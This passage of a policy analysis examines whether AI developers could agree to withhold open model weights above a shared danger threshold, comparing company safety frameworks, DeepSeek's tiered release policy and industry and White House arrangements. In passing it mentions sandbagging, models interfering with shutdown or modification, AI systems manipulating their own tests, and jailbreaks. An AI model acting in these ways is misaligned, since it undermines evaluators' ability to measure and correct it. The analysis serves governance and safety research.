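In December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks. Nvidia and Magic had joined the original ten, which left eight of the twenty signatories without one: the same six companies plus 01.AI and MiniMax. At least six of those eight publish model weights, so compliance has been weakest among companies that cannot withdraw their models after release. Some of them may believe their models are too weak to count as frontier AI. That would be a fair reason to publish a short framework, but a poor reason to publish nothing after signing.

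The most recent check, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers only some of the companies. It found that Mistral and Zhipu still had no published framework on June 3, 2026. Mistral may have written one that the public can't see, because it has also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies to give regulators a framework. However, the Seoul commitments require companies to publish their frameworks.

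Some of the published frameworks lack elements that the companies promised. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting deployment in nine, but only eight had both. Those two elements are close to the core of paragraphs II and IV, so by this measure 40% of the signatories had put the main promise in writing.

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the safety organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers acknowledge that this is a demanding standard for a young industry. More tellingly, they found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, so an outsider often can't tell whether a company has broken its commitments.

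Several companies have also weakened their promises since signing. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of its reviewers share that outlook. But the companies' own documents clearly show the changes at Anthropic and OpenAI.

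### Signatories that release weights

Five signatories are especially relevant to an agreement on releasing weights. The table combines METR's count from December 2025 with the Future of Life Institute's from June 2026.

| Developer | Published framework | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral | None by June 2026 | – | – |
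| Zhipu (Z.AI) | None by June 2026 | – | – |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None by December 2025 | – | – |

Meta has done the most to put its promise in writing, but has since softened the wording. In its earlier framework, Meta said "we will stop development" and committed to applying a table of measures if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk. The matching sentence in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* keeps the measures but omits the promise to stop development.

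Meta has also returned to open weights. It released Muse Glimmer for download on August 10, 2026, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026). It planned to do the same with Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again as Zuckerberg media blitz* (2026). Both models may be below Meta's thresholds, so Meta hasn't necessarily broken its promise. But its plans show that a company can sign the commitments, publish a framework and still intend to release the weights of the best model it sells.

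Nvidia's framework sets conditions for halting development but none for halting deployment. This gap is awkward for a company that publishes weights, because the decision to publish usually comes after development has finished.

Mistral came last of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index and told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers decide how to fine-tune a model and which safety controls to add. The objection has some merit, since several of the index's measures suit hosted services better, but it doesn't explain the missing framework. A framework could describe how Mistral decides that a model is safe enough to hand over to customers.

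The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, saw no conflict between the two positions. Its chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, said in a statement for the signing that the institute was "committed to open source its large language models."

Zhipu is the most interesting of the five because it has been more careful in practice than in its written policies. It released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026, citing the risk of misuse. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Zhipu widened access and offered an API. It published the weights only after completing safety evaluations.

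In November, Zhipu co-wrote the guidelines by Tse and colleagues, which sort models into three zones. A green model can go straight to open-weight release. A yellow model calls for a staged or restricted release, such as access for vetted researchers or hosted access while the developer evaluates the weights. For a red model, the developer suspends release. The guidelines are close to a version of the Seoul commitments rewritten for open weights, but they don't bind even Zhipu.

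### Whether the commitments changed anything

The best evidence that the Seoul commitments led companies to publish safety frameworks is the timing. Three of the first sixteen signatories had a framework before the summit and ten had one by the deadline, with Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all publishing in the last two weeks. Europe's code of practice and California's law came later in 2025, so neither could yet compel them. Companies may have been preparing for regulation anyway, but the rush just before the deadline suggests that it influenced them.

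The commitments also gave companies and lawmakers a common structure. Zhang and colleagues describe European, Californian and New York rules converging on similar frameworks. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, predicted at the signing that the commitments would help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation," and he seems to have been right. Twenty companies have already accepted that some models are too dangerous to deploy, and developers negotiating a withholding agreement could start from that principle. They would still have to agree on a threshold and on who would test models against it.

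One reason to think little changed is that eight signatories had published nothing ten months after the deadline, and the commitments imposed no consequence for missing it. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

There is also little sign that the commitments affected decisions about weights. Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek all delayed releasing weights at some point in 2026. Zhipu and MiniMax had signed the commitments but had no published framework at the latest count, and DeepSeek had never signed. The three companies probably had reasons for caution other than a threshold they had set because of Seoul.

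## Drawing a capability line that several developers could share

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments each chose their own thresholds. To withhold weights jointly, developers would need a shared threshold, and they would first have to decide what it measures. They could pick a fixed level of dangerous ability, measured for example by how much a model helps a novice make a virus. They could set the threshold relative to what people can already download, which is the idea behind marginal risk. Or they could use a proxy that is easier to measure, usually the amount of computing used to train the model.

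### One model, three lines

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model called Larch. Testers remove its refusals and estimate that a novice using it would have a 12% chance of completing the main steps in making a dangerous virus. With the best model already available for download, the chance is 6%. Larch has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which comes to about 9 × 10^24 operations for Larch.

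The table applies three possible agreements to Larch. The compute agreement sets its limit at 10^25 operations, the figure above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The last column shows the result after a developer outside the agreement publishes a model that gives a novice a 16% chance.

| Members may release a model if | Larch today | Larch after the outsider's release |
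|---|---|---|
| A novice's chance is at most 10% | Withhold | Withhold |
| It adds at most 5 points to the best downloadable model | Withhold | Release |
| Training took at most 10^25 operations | Release | Release |

The compute line lets Larch through because it measures the compute used in training rather than danger. The line has practical advantages because a developer knows roughly where a model will fall before training starts, and nobody has to run sensitive experiments on viruses to find out. But the compute needed for a given ability falls as methods improve. If it halves each year, a model that would have needed 10^25 operations needs only 2.5 × 10^24 two years later. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, which transfers some of the ability with little compute.

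Compute is more useful for deciding which models to test. California's SB 53 uses it this way, defining a frontier model partly by a threshold of 10^26 operations. Large developers must then describe their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The European code of practice, as reproduced by METR, also calls for developers to define measurable risk tiers by capability.

### How one outsider can move a relative line

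Under the relative agreement, the outsider's release raised every member's limit from 11% to 21%, though none of them had a say in it. A member could now publish a model more dangerous than the outsider's without breaking its promise. If that model gave a novice a 21% chance, the other members' limit would rise to 26%.

A stricter version would let members match the best downloadable model but not beat it. Members could then no longer raise the line themselves, but a developer outside the agreement still could, even one that does no safety testing.

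There is a reasonable case for letting the line rise after the outsider's release, since Larch's developer would otherwise probably leave the agreement rather than lose users for little benefit. But two models with similar scores may not be equally dangerous. The outsider's model might need a room full of specialised chips, while Larch runs on a single machine. Members could therefore keep the line fixed and raise it only by joint decision, after someone has properly compared the two models.

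Several companies have already partly solved this problem by fixing the baseline they use to measure how much a model helps. According to the excerpts in METR's comparison, OpenAI compares a novice using its model with one who has the tools available in 2021, and Google's baseline includes no generative AI. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's release in 2026 changes none of these baselines. Meta's 2025 framework was more exposed to rivals' releases because its test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, and a model no longer does so once another can provide the same help.

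However, companies can still consider rivals' models when deciding what to do about a model that has crossed the line. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. Google reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. The framework also makes an exception for weights, allowing Google to accept a lower level of security if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. Anthropic allows arguments from marginal risk too, but if such an argument plays a major role in a risk report, the company's board and a trust that helps oversee it must approve the report. OpenAI has its own clause on rivals' safeguards. Members of a withholding agreement would have to rule out such exceptions, or at least agree on who may invoke them.

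### Where the companies' thresholds agree

The next table compares the levels at which four companies call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's entries come from its April 2025 framework, which OpenAI (2026) still described in May as the foundation of its approach. Anthropic's come from the version in force since July 2026. Google's come from its April 2026 version, except the wording on biological weapons, which comes from the previous version. Meta's come from its 2025 framework, which it has since replaced.

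| Company | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Meaningful help for a novice in creating a known threat | Automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | AI that improves itself |
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using a weapon that could be catastrophic | No threshold | AI capable of serious sabotage in high-stakes settings; automated research |
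| Google | Help for people with low to medium resources that leads to severe harm | Help with attacks that could cause severe harm | Automated AI research; stealth and awareness of its own situation |
| Meta (2025) | Small groups of low or moderate skill succeeding at complex laboratory work | Automated break-in at a well-protected company network | No threshold |

The biological thresholds are close enough to merge. All four companies worry about people without expert training who could make a known weapon with a model's help. A shared version might forbid release if a model, after fine-tuning, gives someone with basic technical training significant help in making a known biological weapon, compared with working without generative AI. Developers would still have to decide whether the test covers using the weapon as well as making it, and how deadly the weapon must be. Anthropic's threshold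 requires the potential for catastrophic damage, while Meta's covered medium-impact weapons.

Such a line could restrict releases immediately. Anthropic already maintains the protections it links to this level, including filters that block dangerous questions and special access for trusted users. An open-weight model as capable as today's best closed models might well be above the line.

A shared cyber threshold would take more negotiation. Anthropic's current table of thresholds doesn't include one. The other three describe similar dangers, but a model that can find software flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders, so developers would have to agree on how much defensive benefit justifies a release. They would also have to choose a level, since a threshold at OpenAI's High level would cover many more models than one at its Critical level.

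Loss of control is the hardest area in which to set a shared threshold, partly because the companies mean different things by it. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) extends Google's framework to models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. OpenAI tracks self-improvement, but when it published *Updating our Preparedness Framework* it was still studying how to assess autonomous replication and "sandbagging," in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, points out that cyber capability is the only category in which OpenAI's thresholds trigger safeguards against a misaligned model.

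Some of these thresholds also depend on facts that nobody can learn from the weights alone. Anthropic's sabotage threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets. The developer of an open-weight model can't know whether its users will deploy it that way. Anthropic's threshold for automated research would be met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI doubled the pace of progress. Google may judge automated research partly by how much its own work is speeding up. An outside tester would need each company's records to check either research threshold.

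### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek has the most detailed public rules of any open-source-first developer on when to withhold weights. Its policy, a 12-page summary in the Transparency Center on its website, combines a relative line with a fixed one and covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek assigns a separate tier in each area. So a model with unremarkable overall scores can still be placed in the top tier for cyberattacks.

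According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, the tests assess what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in a given channel reduce the risk enough. Tendency matters because a model that can deceive people may have no inclination to. DeepSeek's filters protect only the hosted version, so it approves hosted service and open-weight release separately.

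DeepSeek then compares the model with two reference sets, one of downloadable models and one of leading closed models.

| Tier | Ability in a risk area | Conditions for releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest downloadable model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest downloadable model, but below the leading closed ones | An analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, strict safeguards, tests without guardrails and committee approval |
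| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | An analysis against the red lines that shows a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

For an L2 model, DeepSeek prioritizes safeguards that still work after release and must consider releasing the model in stages. The tests without guardrails apply to open-weight candidates at every tier.

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept. The safety margin is the gap between that line and the risk that remains after safeguards. To estimate the risk, DeepSeek records how severe and how likely each harm is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and how much risk the release adds, both by itself and cumulatively. The cumulative figure should show the gradual build-up of risk that Birch's marginal rule missed. ChinaTechNews reports that the policy takes its red-line categories from a framework by Concordia AI and the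 Shanghai AI Laboratory. Other developers could adopt the same categories.

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the release does not go ahead. DeepSeek can pause it, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Removing an ability from a finished model is the least promising of these options because existing methods have held up poorly.

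DeepSeek's AI ethics committee oversees the policy and must approve any L2 or L3 release of weights. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and from teams such as safety, legal and product. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that the committee can invite outside experts when necessary. The teams that evaluate models are separate from those that release them. With each release, DeepSeek will publish a summary of the test results and its reasons for going ahead.

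Larch shows how the relative part of the policy works. Today Larch would be at least L2 for biological risk, because it is more dangerous than anything available for download. After the outsider's release, Larch would drop to L1, and DeepSeek could publish its weights without the red-line analysis. So the policy's fixed limit applies only to models that match or beat the best downloadable one.

The boundary between L2 and L3 rises when a closed developer launches a stronger hosted model. A DeepSeek model could then drop from L3 to L2, even though its weights are no safer to publish, because nobody can download the closed model. The analysis against red lines still applies at L2, which reduces the risk from this change. Developers that wanted to share this policy could fix most of the problem by requiring that analysis, with a documented margin, for every capable model.

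They would also need to make the red lines more precise, because two developers could follow the same text honestly and reach opposite decisions about the same model. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert judgment without fixed numerical limits and has not committed to publishing its full margin analyses. 程 calls measuring the margin an unsolved problem for the whole industry.

### Testing what an attacker could make of a model

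Removing the filters shows what an ordinary user could do with downloaded weights, but a determined attacker can also train the model to be better at causing harm. The best-known attempt to measure the effect of such training is OpenAI's study of its gpt-oss models, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025).

Before making an irreversible decision, OpenAI tested how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger model. Its researchers removed the model's tendency to refuse, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, to make it as capable as they could in biology and cyberattacks. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cyberattacks, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice hacking problems.

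They then compared the altered models with other open and closed ones. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that was below the High threshold in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have slightly increased what was possible in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

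The study tested gpt-oss against a fixed capability line, High, and a relative one, the capabilities of other open models. Gpt-oss passed both tests, so OpenAI never had to say which would prevail if the two conflicted. An agreement among developers would have to settle that in advance.

This method is much closer to what an agreement needs than a test of the model as released. OpenAI's researchers had better training tools than most attackers, which makes the result more reassuring. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and the result reflects the techniques of mid-2025. An attacker with a copy of gpt-oss can keep trying newer techniques. A small developer may also lack the staff and computers to attack its own model this thoroughly, and an outside tester would need both.

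### Whether a threshold is too uncertain to contract on

Developers might reasonably hesitate to sign a contract that depends on such tests. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment. Google accepts that its assessments will often be partly subjective. A court or an arbitrator would struggle to decide when a shared threshold applies if the companies can't say exactly when their own do.

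One reply is to set the trigger conservatively, so that developers withhold a model when it might be over the line. Google does something like this with "alert thresholds," designed to go off before a model reaches a critical level. OpenAI also acted on a suspicion in August 2026, when it concluded after several days of tests on its Astra model that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). This standard is much easier to apply than one that requires proof that a model is dangerous.

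Conservative triggers have a drawback, though. Suppose the agreed limit is a 10% chance of success for a novice, and the tester's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Members should withhold a model whose true figure is 12% but be free to publish one whose true figure is 6%.

| Withhold if the estimate is above | Chance of releasing the 12% model | Chance of withholding the 6% model |
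|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 9% |
| 5% | 1% | 63% |

Lowering the trigger almost eliminates the chance of releasing the dangerous model, but the harmless model now fails the test more often than it passes. That burden would fall mostly on open-source-first developers. Withholding a harmless model is still a less serious mistake than releasing a dangerous one, because a developer can release a wrongly withheld model after more testing. The agreement could make this easier by treating a failed test as a temporary hold and setting a deadline for a more careful second test.

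The other reply is to use a common tester and make the contract depend on its finding instead of the model's true ability, which nobody knows exactly. Some insurance policies similarly pay out when a named weather station records a certain wind speed, so the parties don't have to agree on how bad the storm was. A developer that published weights after the tester found the model above the threshold would clearly be in breach. A common tester would also stop each firm from choosing whichever method gave the most convenient answer, which is a concern because outsiders have so little influence on existing policies. One analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that Google's framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

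Deciding who would employ the tester is a separate problem. A common tester could also be wrong about every member's models at once. Anthropic warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. If a model hides a dangerous ability that an attacker later draws out, the members could all follow a clear contract and still release dangerous weights. Regular updates to the tests would help, provided the members agree beforehand that the tester can make them without a new negotiation.

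For biological weapons, these replies seem good enough to make a contract workable. The companies already describe nearly the same danger, and a tester can roughly estimate how much a model helps a novice. A contract on cyberattacks would be possible once developers chose a level and decided how to count the benefits to defenders. The objection still stands for loss of control, because the companies haven't agreed on what a tester should measure.

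## The Frontier Model Forum, Partnership on AI and White House pledges

Developers that wanted to negotiate a shared threshold could start from several existing arrangements. Large American companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and many of them helped Partnership on AI, a non-profit, write voluntary guidance on releasing models. Several have also signed joint pledges at the White House. None of these obliges a company to keep a model's weights private. Partnership on AI comes closest, by advising developers to restrict access to the most advanced models at first.

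### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. They announced it a week after President Joe Biden met seven AI companies to seek voluntary safeguards, according to AIwire's *Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic Form Coalition for Responsible AI* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined later, and by December 2025 each of the six had one board seat.

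The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists three conditions for membership. A company must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a documented record of safety work, and intend to contribute to the Forum. Neither these conditions nor the published terms on information sharing limit what a member may release. OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025 while it was a member. The annual report doesn't discuss open weights.

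The Forum has, however, done some of the groundwork for a shared threshold. In May 2025 it published a brief describing an emerging industry consensus on biological risk. The brief identifies the point at which a model's abilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. This suggests that developers could merge their biological thresholds, but a developer whose model crossed the shared threshold could still add safeguards and publish the weights.

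The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that the Forum's founders and several philanthropies set up in 2023. The fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on fixing problems in virus experiments. Forum members could all run this test on their models and compare scores. The test measures practical knowledge, but developers would still have to decide how much makes a model too dangerous to publish.

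The Forum would need to grow if members wanted it to do the testing itself. Its operating revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year, which wouldn't pay for many tests of what a skilled attacker could do with each member's models.

### Sharing warnings between competitors

In March 2025 all the Forum's members signed an agreement on sharing safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories:

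- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.
- Threats, meaning attempts to access or manipulate a model without permission.
- Capabilities of concern, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks.

Sharing is voluntary, and at first only members could take part. The third category is the most relevant to weights. If one member found that its new model could guide a novice through making a virus, it could tell the other five, which could then check their own models before publishing anything. But a member that received the warning could still release an equally dangerous model without breaking the agreement.

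The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says that by February 2026 members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It gives no example of a member warning others about a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, so it's hard to tell whether companies share the information that would matter most in deciding whether to release weights.

The Forum planned to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, beginning with other frontier developers. An agreement on weights would also need to cover companies outside the Forum. The Forum describes its existing arrangements as compliant with antitrust law, but in May its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) still called for clearer legal frameworks and protections.

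Members have reportedly also worked together against adversarial distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a leading model's answers without permission. The evidence for this cooperation is thin. The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors* estimates that a copy could reach 80% to 90% of the original's performance with much less computing power.

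Distillation is a way around any agreement not to release weights. If a member kept its weights private but sold hosted access, an outsider could train a copy on the model's answers and publish the copy's weights. Members would therefore also have to protect their hosted models from copying. They have a commercial reason to do so, which may make it easier to cooperate on preventing distillation than on withholding weights.

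Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which make up half of the Forum's members, hope to launch their own safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The new body may give them another place to negotiate.

### How Partnership on AI matches models to practices

Partnership on AI is a group of more than 100 companies, universities, media organisations and civil society groups. In 2021 it recommended that researchers, research leaders, conferences and journals consider possible harms before publishing AI research. Its later guidance directly addresses model releases.

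Partnership on AI published *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley Park summit. Its 22 guidelines cover topics such as outside testing, incident reporting and the treatment of data workers. More than 40 institutions helped write it, and the working group included staff from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Developers use the guidance through a website. They first pick one of three types of model, choosing the more capable type if they are unsure.

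| Model type | Description | Examples given |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized narrow purpose | Built for one well-defined task, with less potential for harm | Music generators |
| Advanced narrow and general purpose | Generates realistic content, works across many tasks, or could help with an attack if misused | GPT-4, Claude, Llama |
| Paradigm-shifting or frontier | Significantly more capable than the current state of the art | Extremely large multimodal models |

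The developer then picks one of four types of release: open access, which includes at least the weights; hosted access; closed development inside the company; or a limited research release. The website lists the guidelines for that combination of model and release type, with both minimum and more ambitious practices. All 22 guidelines apply to a frontier model with hosted access, and fewer apply to a specialized model.

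Partnership on AI provides no list of practices for developers that select a frontier model and open access. It instead recommends that they "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" until they are confident they can manage the risks. Open access may become viable later if the developer can demonstrate adequate safeguards.

Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) summarised Partnership on AI's guidance as a recommendation against open release for the most capable models. That summary fairly describes the first step, but Partnership on AI recommended an order of release that could eventually include publishing the weights. It didn't specify what safeguards would be adequate.

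The categories also make the guidance a poor substitute for a threshold based on danger. The guidance permits open release of *advanced* models, the middle type, even though one sign of an advanced model is the ability to help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. The frontier category depends mainly on how far a model exceeds its competitors.

Suppose a developer builds the first model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. If the model is well ahead of others, it counts as a frontier model, and the developer should restrict access. A year later, several rivals have caught up. A new model with the same ability may now count only as advanced, and its developer can follow the guidelines for open release, even if all comparable models are still available only as hosted services.

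Another sign of a frontier model, by contrast, is now too broad. The sign is that users can have the model act directly in the real world, beyond processing information. That was unusual in 2023, but leading models now routinely work as agents that carry out tasks. Taken literally, the sign would extend the cautious advice to many harmless models.

### How the advice changed

In April 2024, Partnership on AI (2024) responded to a US government request for comments on open-weight models. It repeated its advice on frontier models but argued that the government should place special restrictions on open models only when they pose a greater or different risk than closed ones. This is a form of marginal risk test, but it compares open models with closed ones instead of with everything people can already use. Partnership on AI counted it as a relevant difference that a release can't be reversed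 and that published models are hard to monitor.

Partnership on AI also held a workshop with the code-sharing platform GitHub to discuss who should manage the risks of open models. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) described 15 measures and divided responsibility for them among developers, companies that adapt models, platforms that host them and companies that build apps. For a significantly more capable model, it suggested giving access first to a few trusted partners, then to more researchers and developers, and finally to the public.

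Srikumar and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet set out the risk thresholds that might weigh against open release. Tse and colleagues made the same observation in November 2026, so more than two years of work on frameworks and guidance had not produced them.

Partnership on AI published three checklists in November 2024. Its *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* describes one for frontier models with hosted access, one for frontier models that stay inside a company, and one for open release of advanced models. There was still no checklist for open release of frontier models. The cautious 2023 advice remained in place, but most of the new detail was about making open release safer.

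Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) includes a checklist for frontier models with hosted access, under which each developer defines for itself when a model should not be released. Two companies could both follow the checklist and set very different limits, as they can under the Seoul commitments.

The checklist for open release is more specific about testing. Partnership on AI suggests that developers try to get around their own safeguards before release and fine-tune the model to behave as badly as possible. It also says hosting platforms could review a model's documentation before anyone uploads the model.

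Hosting platforms could be useful parties to a withholding agreement. If the main platforms refused to carry any model above the threshold, developers that broke the agreement or never signed it would find it harder to distribute their weights. But a developer could still post the weights on its own website, and copies would soon spread. Partnership on AI also notes that reviewing uploads could turn a neutral platform into something more like a publisher.

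### Who follows the guidance

It's unclear whether any company has formally adopted the guidance. Partnership on AI's website quotes praise from senior figures at Meta, Microsoft and IBM, among others. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president for AI research, called it one of the most comprehensive frameworks for building and deploying models openly. This praise doesn't commit the companies to following the guidance, and Partnership on AI cautions that the text shouldn't be taken as the view of the people or organisations that contributed to it.

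Partnership on AI planned to study yearly examples of how companies applied the guidance. Practice still appears to vary widely. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which reviewed developers and governments in several jurisdictions, found no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release advanced models openly.

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages, in much the same order that Partnership on AI recommends. Zhipu may have arrived at this approach independently, since it is a natural way to manage a decision that a developer can't reverse.

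### The White House pledges of 2023

The seven companies that met Biden in July 2023 agreed to voluntary commitments. According to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*, eight more joined later that year: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.

According to the White House fact sheet on the original commitments, the companies agreed that a company should release model weights only intentionally and after considering the security risks. This was part of a cybersecurity promise, so the main concern was theft and leaks. A company that had considered the risks could still publish any model weights it chose. Meta was one of the original seven companies, and Stability AI, which joined in the second group, was well known for publishing the weights of its image generators.

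### The testing framework of August 2026

President Donald Trump ordered officials in June 2026 to create a system for reviewing frontier models before launch. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others accepted the resulting framework at a White House meeting on August 4 (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). The administration did not plan to publish the framework.

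Most of what is known comes from the June order and from people familiar with the framework. A developer can voluntarily give the government a nearly finished model for up to 30 days. During that time, the government holds it in a high-security environment, logs access to it and may limit its use by the developer's own staff. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests used to decide this may be classified.

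The framework reportedly applies to closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk. One of Nolan's sources said that officials had not clearly defined "state of the art" or "national security risk." Companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model.

The program excludes open-weight models, for which early testing would help most because developers can't fix a problem that officials find after launch. It therefore also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that most worry officials in Washington, although the developers of those models would be unlikely to join a voluntary American program anyway.

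### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.

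The accord's four layers are internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent models from accessing other systems in unintended ways. The committee receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company fixes the problems they reveal.

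The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no legal duty, although it says that writing the measures into law might eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start."

Detailed press accounts of the accord describe no provision on model weights. The internal controls fit hosted access much better than open release, because a developer can't monitor downloaded copies. An auditor could reasonably conclude that a developer's controls stop working once it publishes the weights, but the accord doesn't require the developer to withhold them, and the auditor can't block a release.

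### What would turn them into a withholding agreement

Rowan, an invented American developer, takes part in all of these arrangements. Its new model is well ahead of its competitors' models. Tests show that, after fine-tuning, the model gives a novice significant help in making a known biological weapon. Rowan wants to publish the weights.

The table places each arrangement on a scale that runs from advice, through sharing information, to a duty not to release.

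| Arrangement | Place on the scale | Effect on Rowan |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI guidance | Advice | Should begin with restricted access |
| Frontier Model Forum | Information sharing | May warn other members about the model |
| 2023 White House commitments | A promise to consider risks | Should think about security before publishing |
| August 2026 framework | Voluntary sharing with government | Apparently none, because the model is open-weight |
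| White House Accord | A promise to maintain controls and audits | Must answer to an auditor and a board committee, neither of which has to approve the release |

Rowan could publish the weights without breaking a firm promise under any of them.

Partnership on AI's guidance would need the most new commitments. Developers would have to promise one another to follow it, replace the frontier category with a fixed level of dangerous ability, and agree on what safeguards would justify release. But civil society groups and universities already take part in the discussion, which might make the resulting threshold more credible than one written by companies alone.

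The Frontier Model Forum already has a channel for confidential warnings and the beginnings of a biological threshold. Its members would still have to promise not to release the weights of models above the threshold, choose who tests the models, and admit more open-weight developers. They could expel a member that broke the promise. Losing access to the others' warnings would be a real penalty, but it would also leave a company that had just shown poor judgment with less safety information.

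The August framework has a tester and a method for deciding which models it covers, which the other arrangements mostly lack. To limit weight releases, it would have to accept open-weight models, and companies would have to agree not to publish the weights of a model that failed testing. A secret threshold would be a problem because developers outside the framework couldn't plan around it. If each company made its promise only to the government, the promises would remain separate unless the companies also relied on one another to comply.

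The accord looks the most like a joint withholding agreement on paper, since the leaders of six competing companies signed the same document and each company will have an outside auditor. It lacks a shared capability threshold and a promise not to release weights above it. The companies could work on both at their regular meetings. But the accord makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*), which gives none of them a say in what another releases. Meta and Nvidia would probably resist a change, since they signed an open letter in favour of open weights two months before the accord.

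## Two precedents: police facial recognition and synthetic DNA

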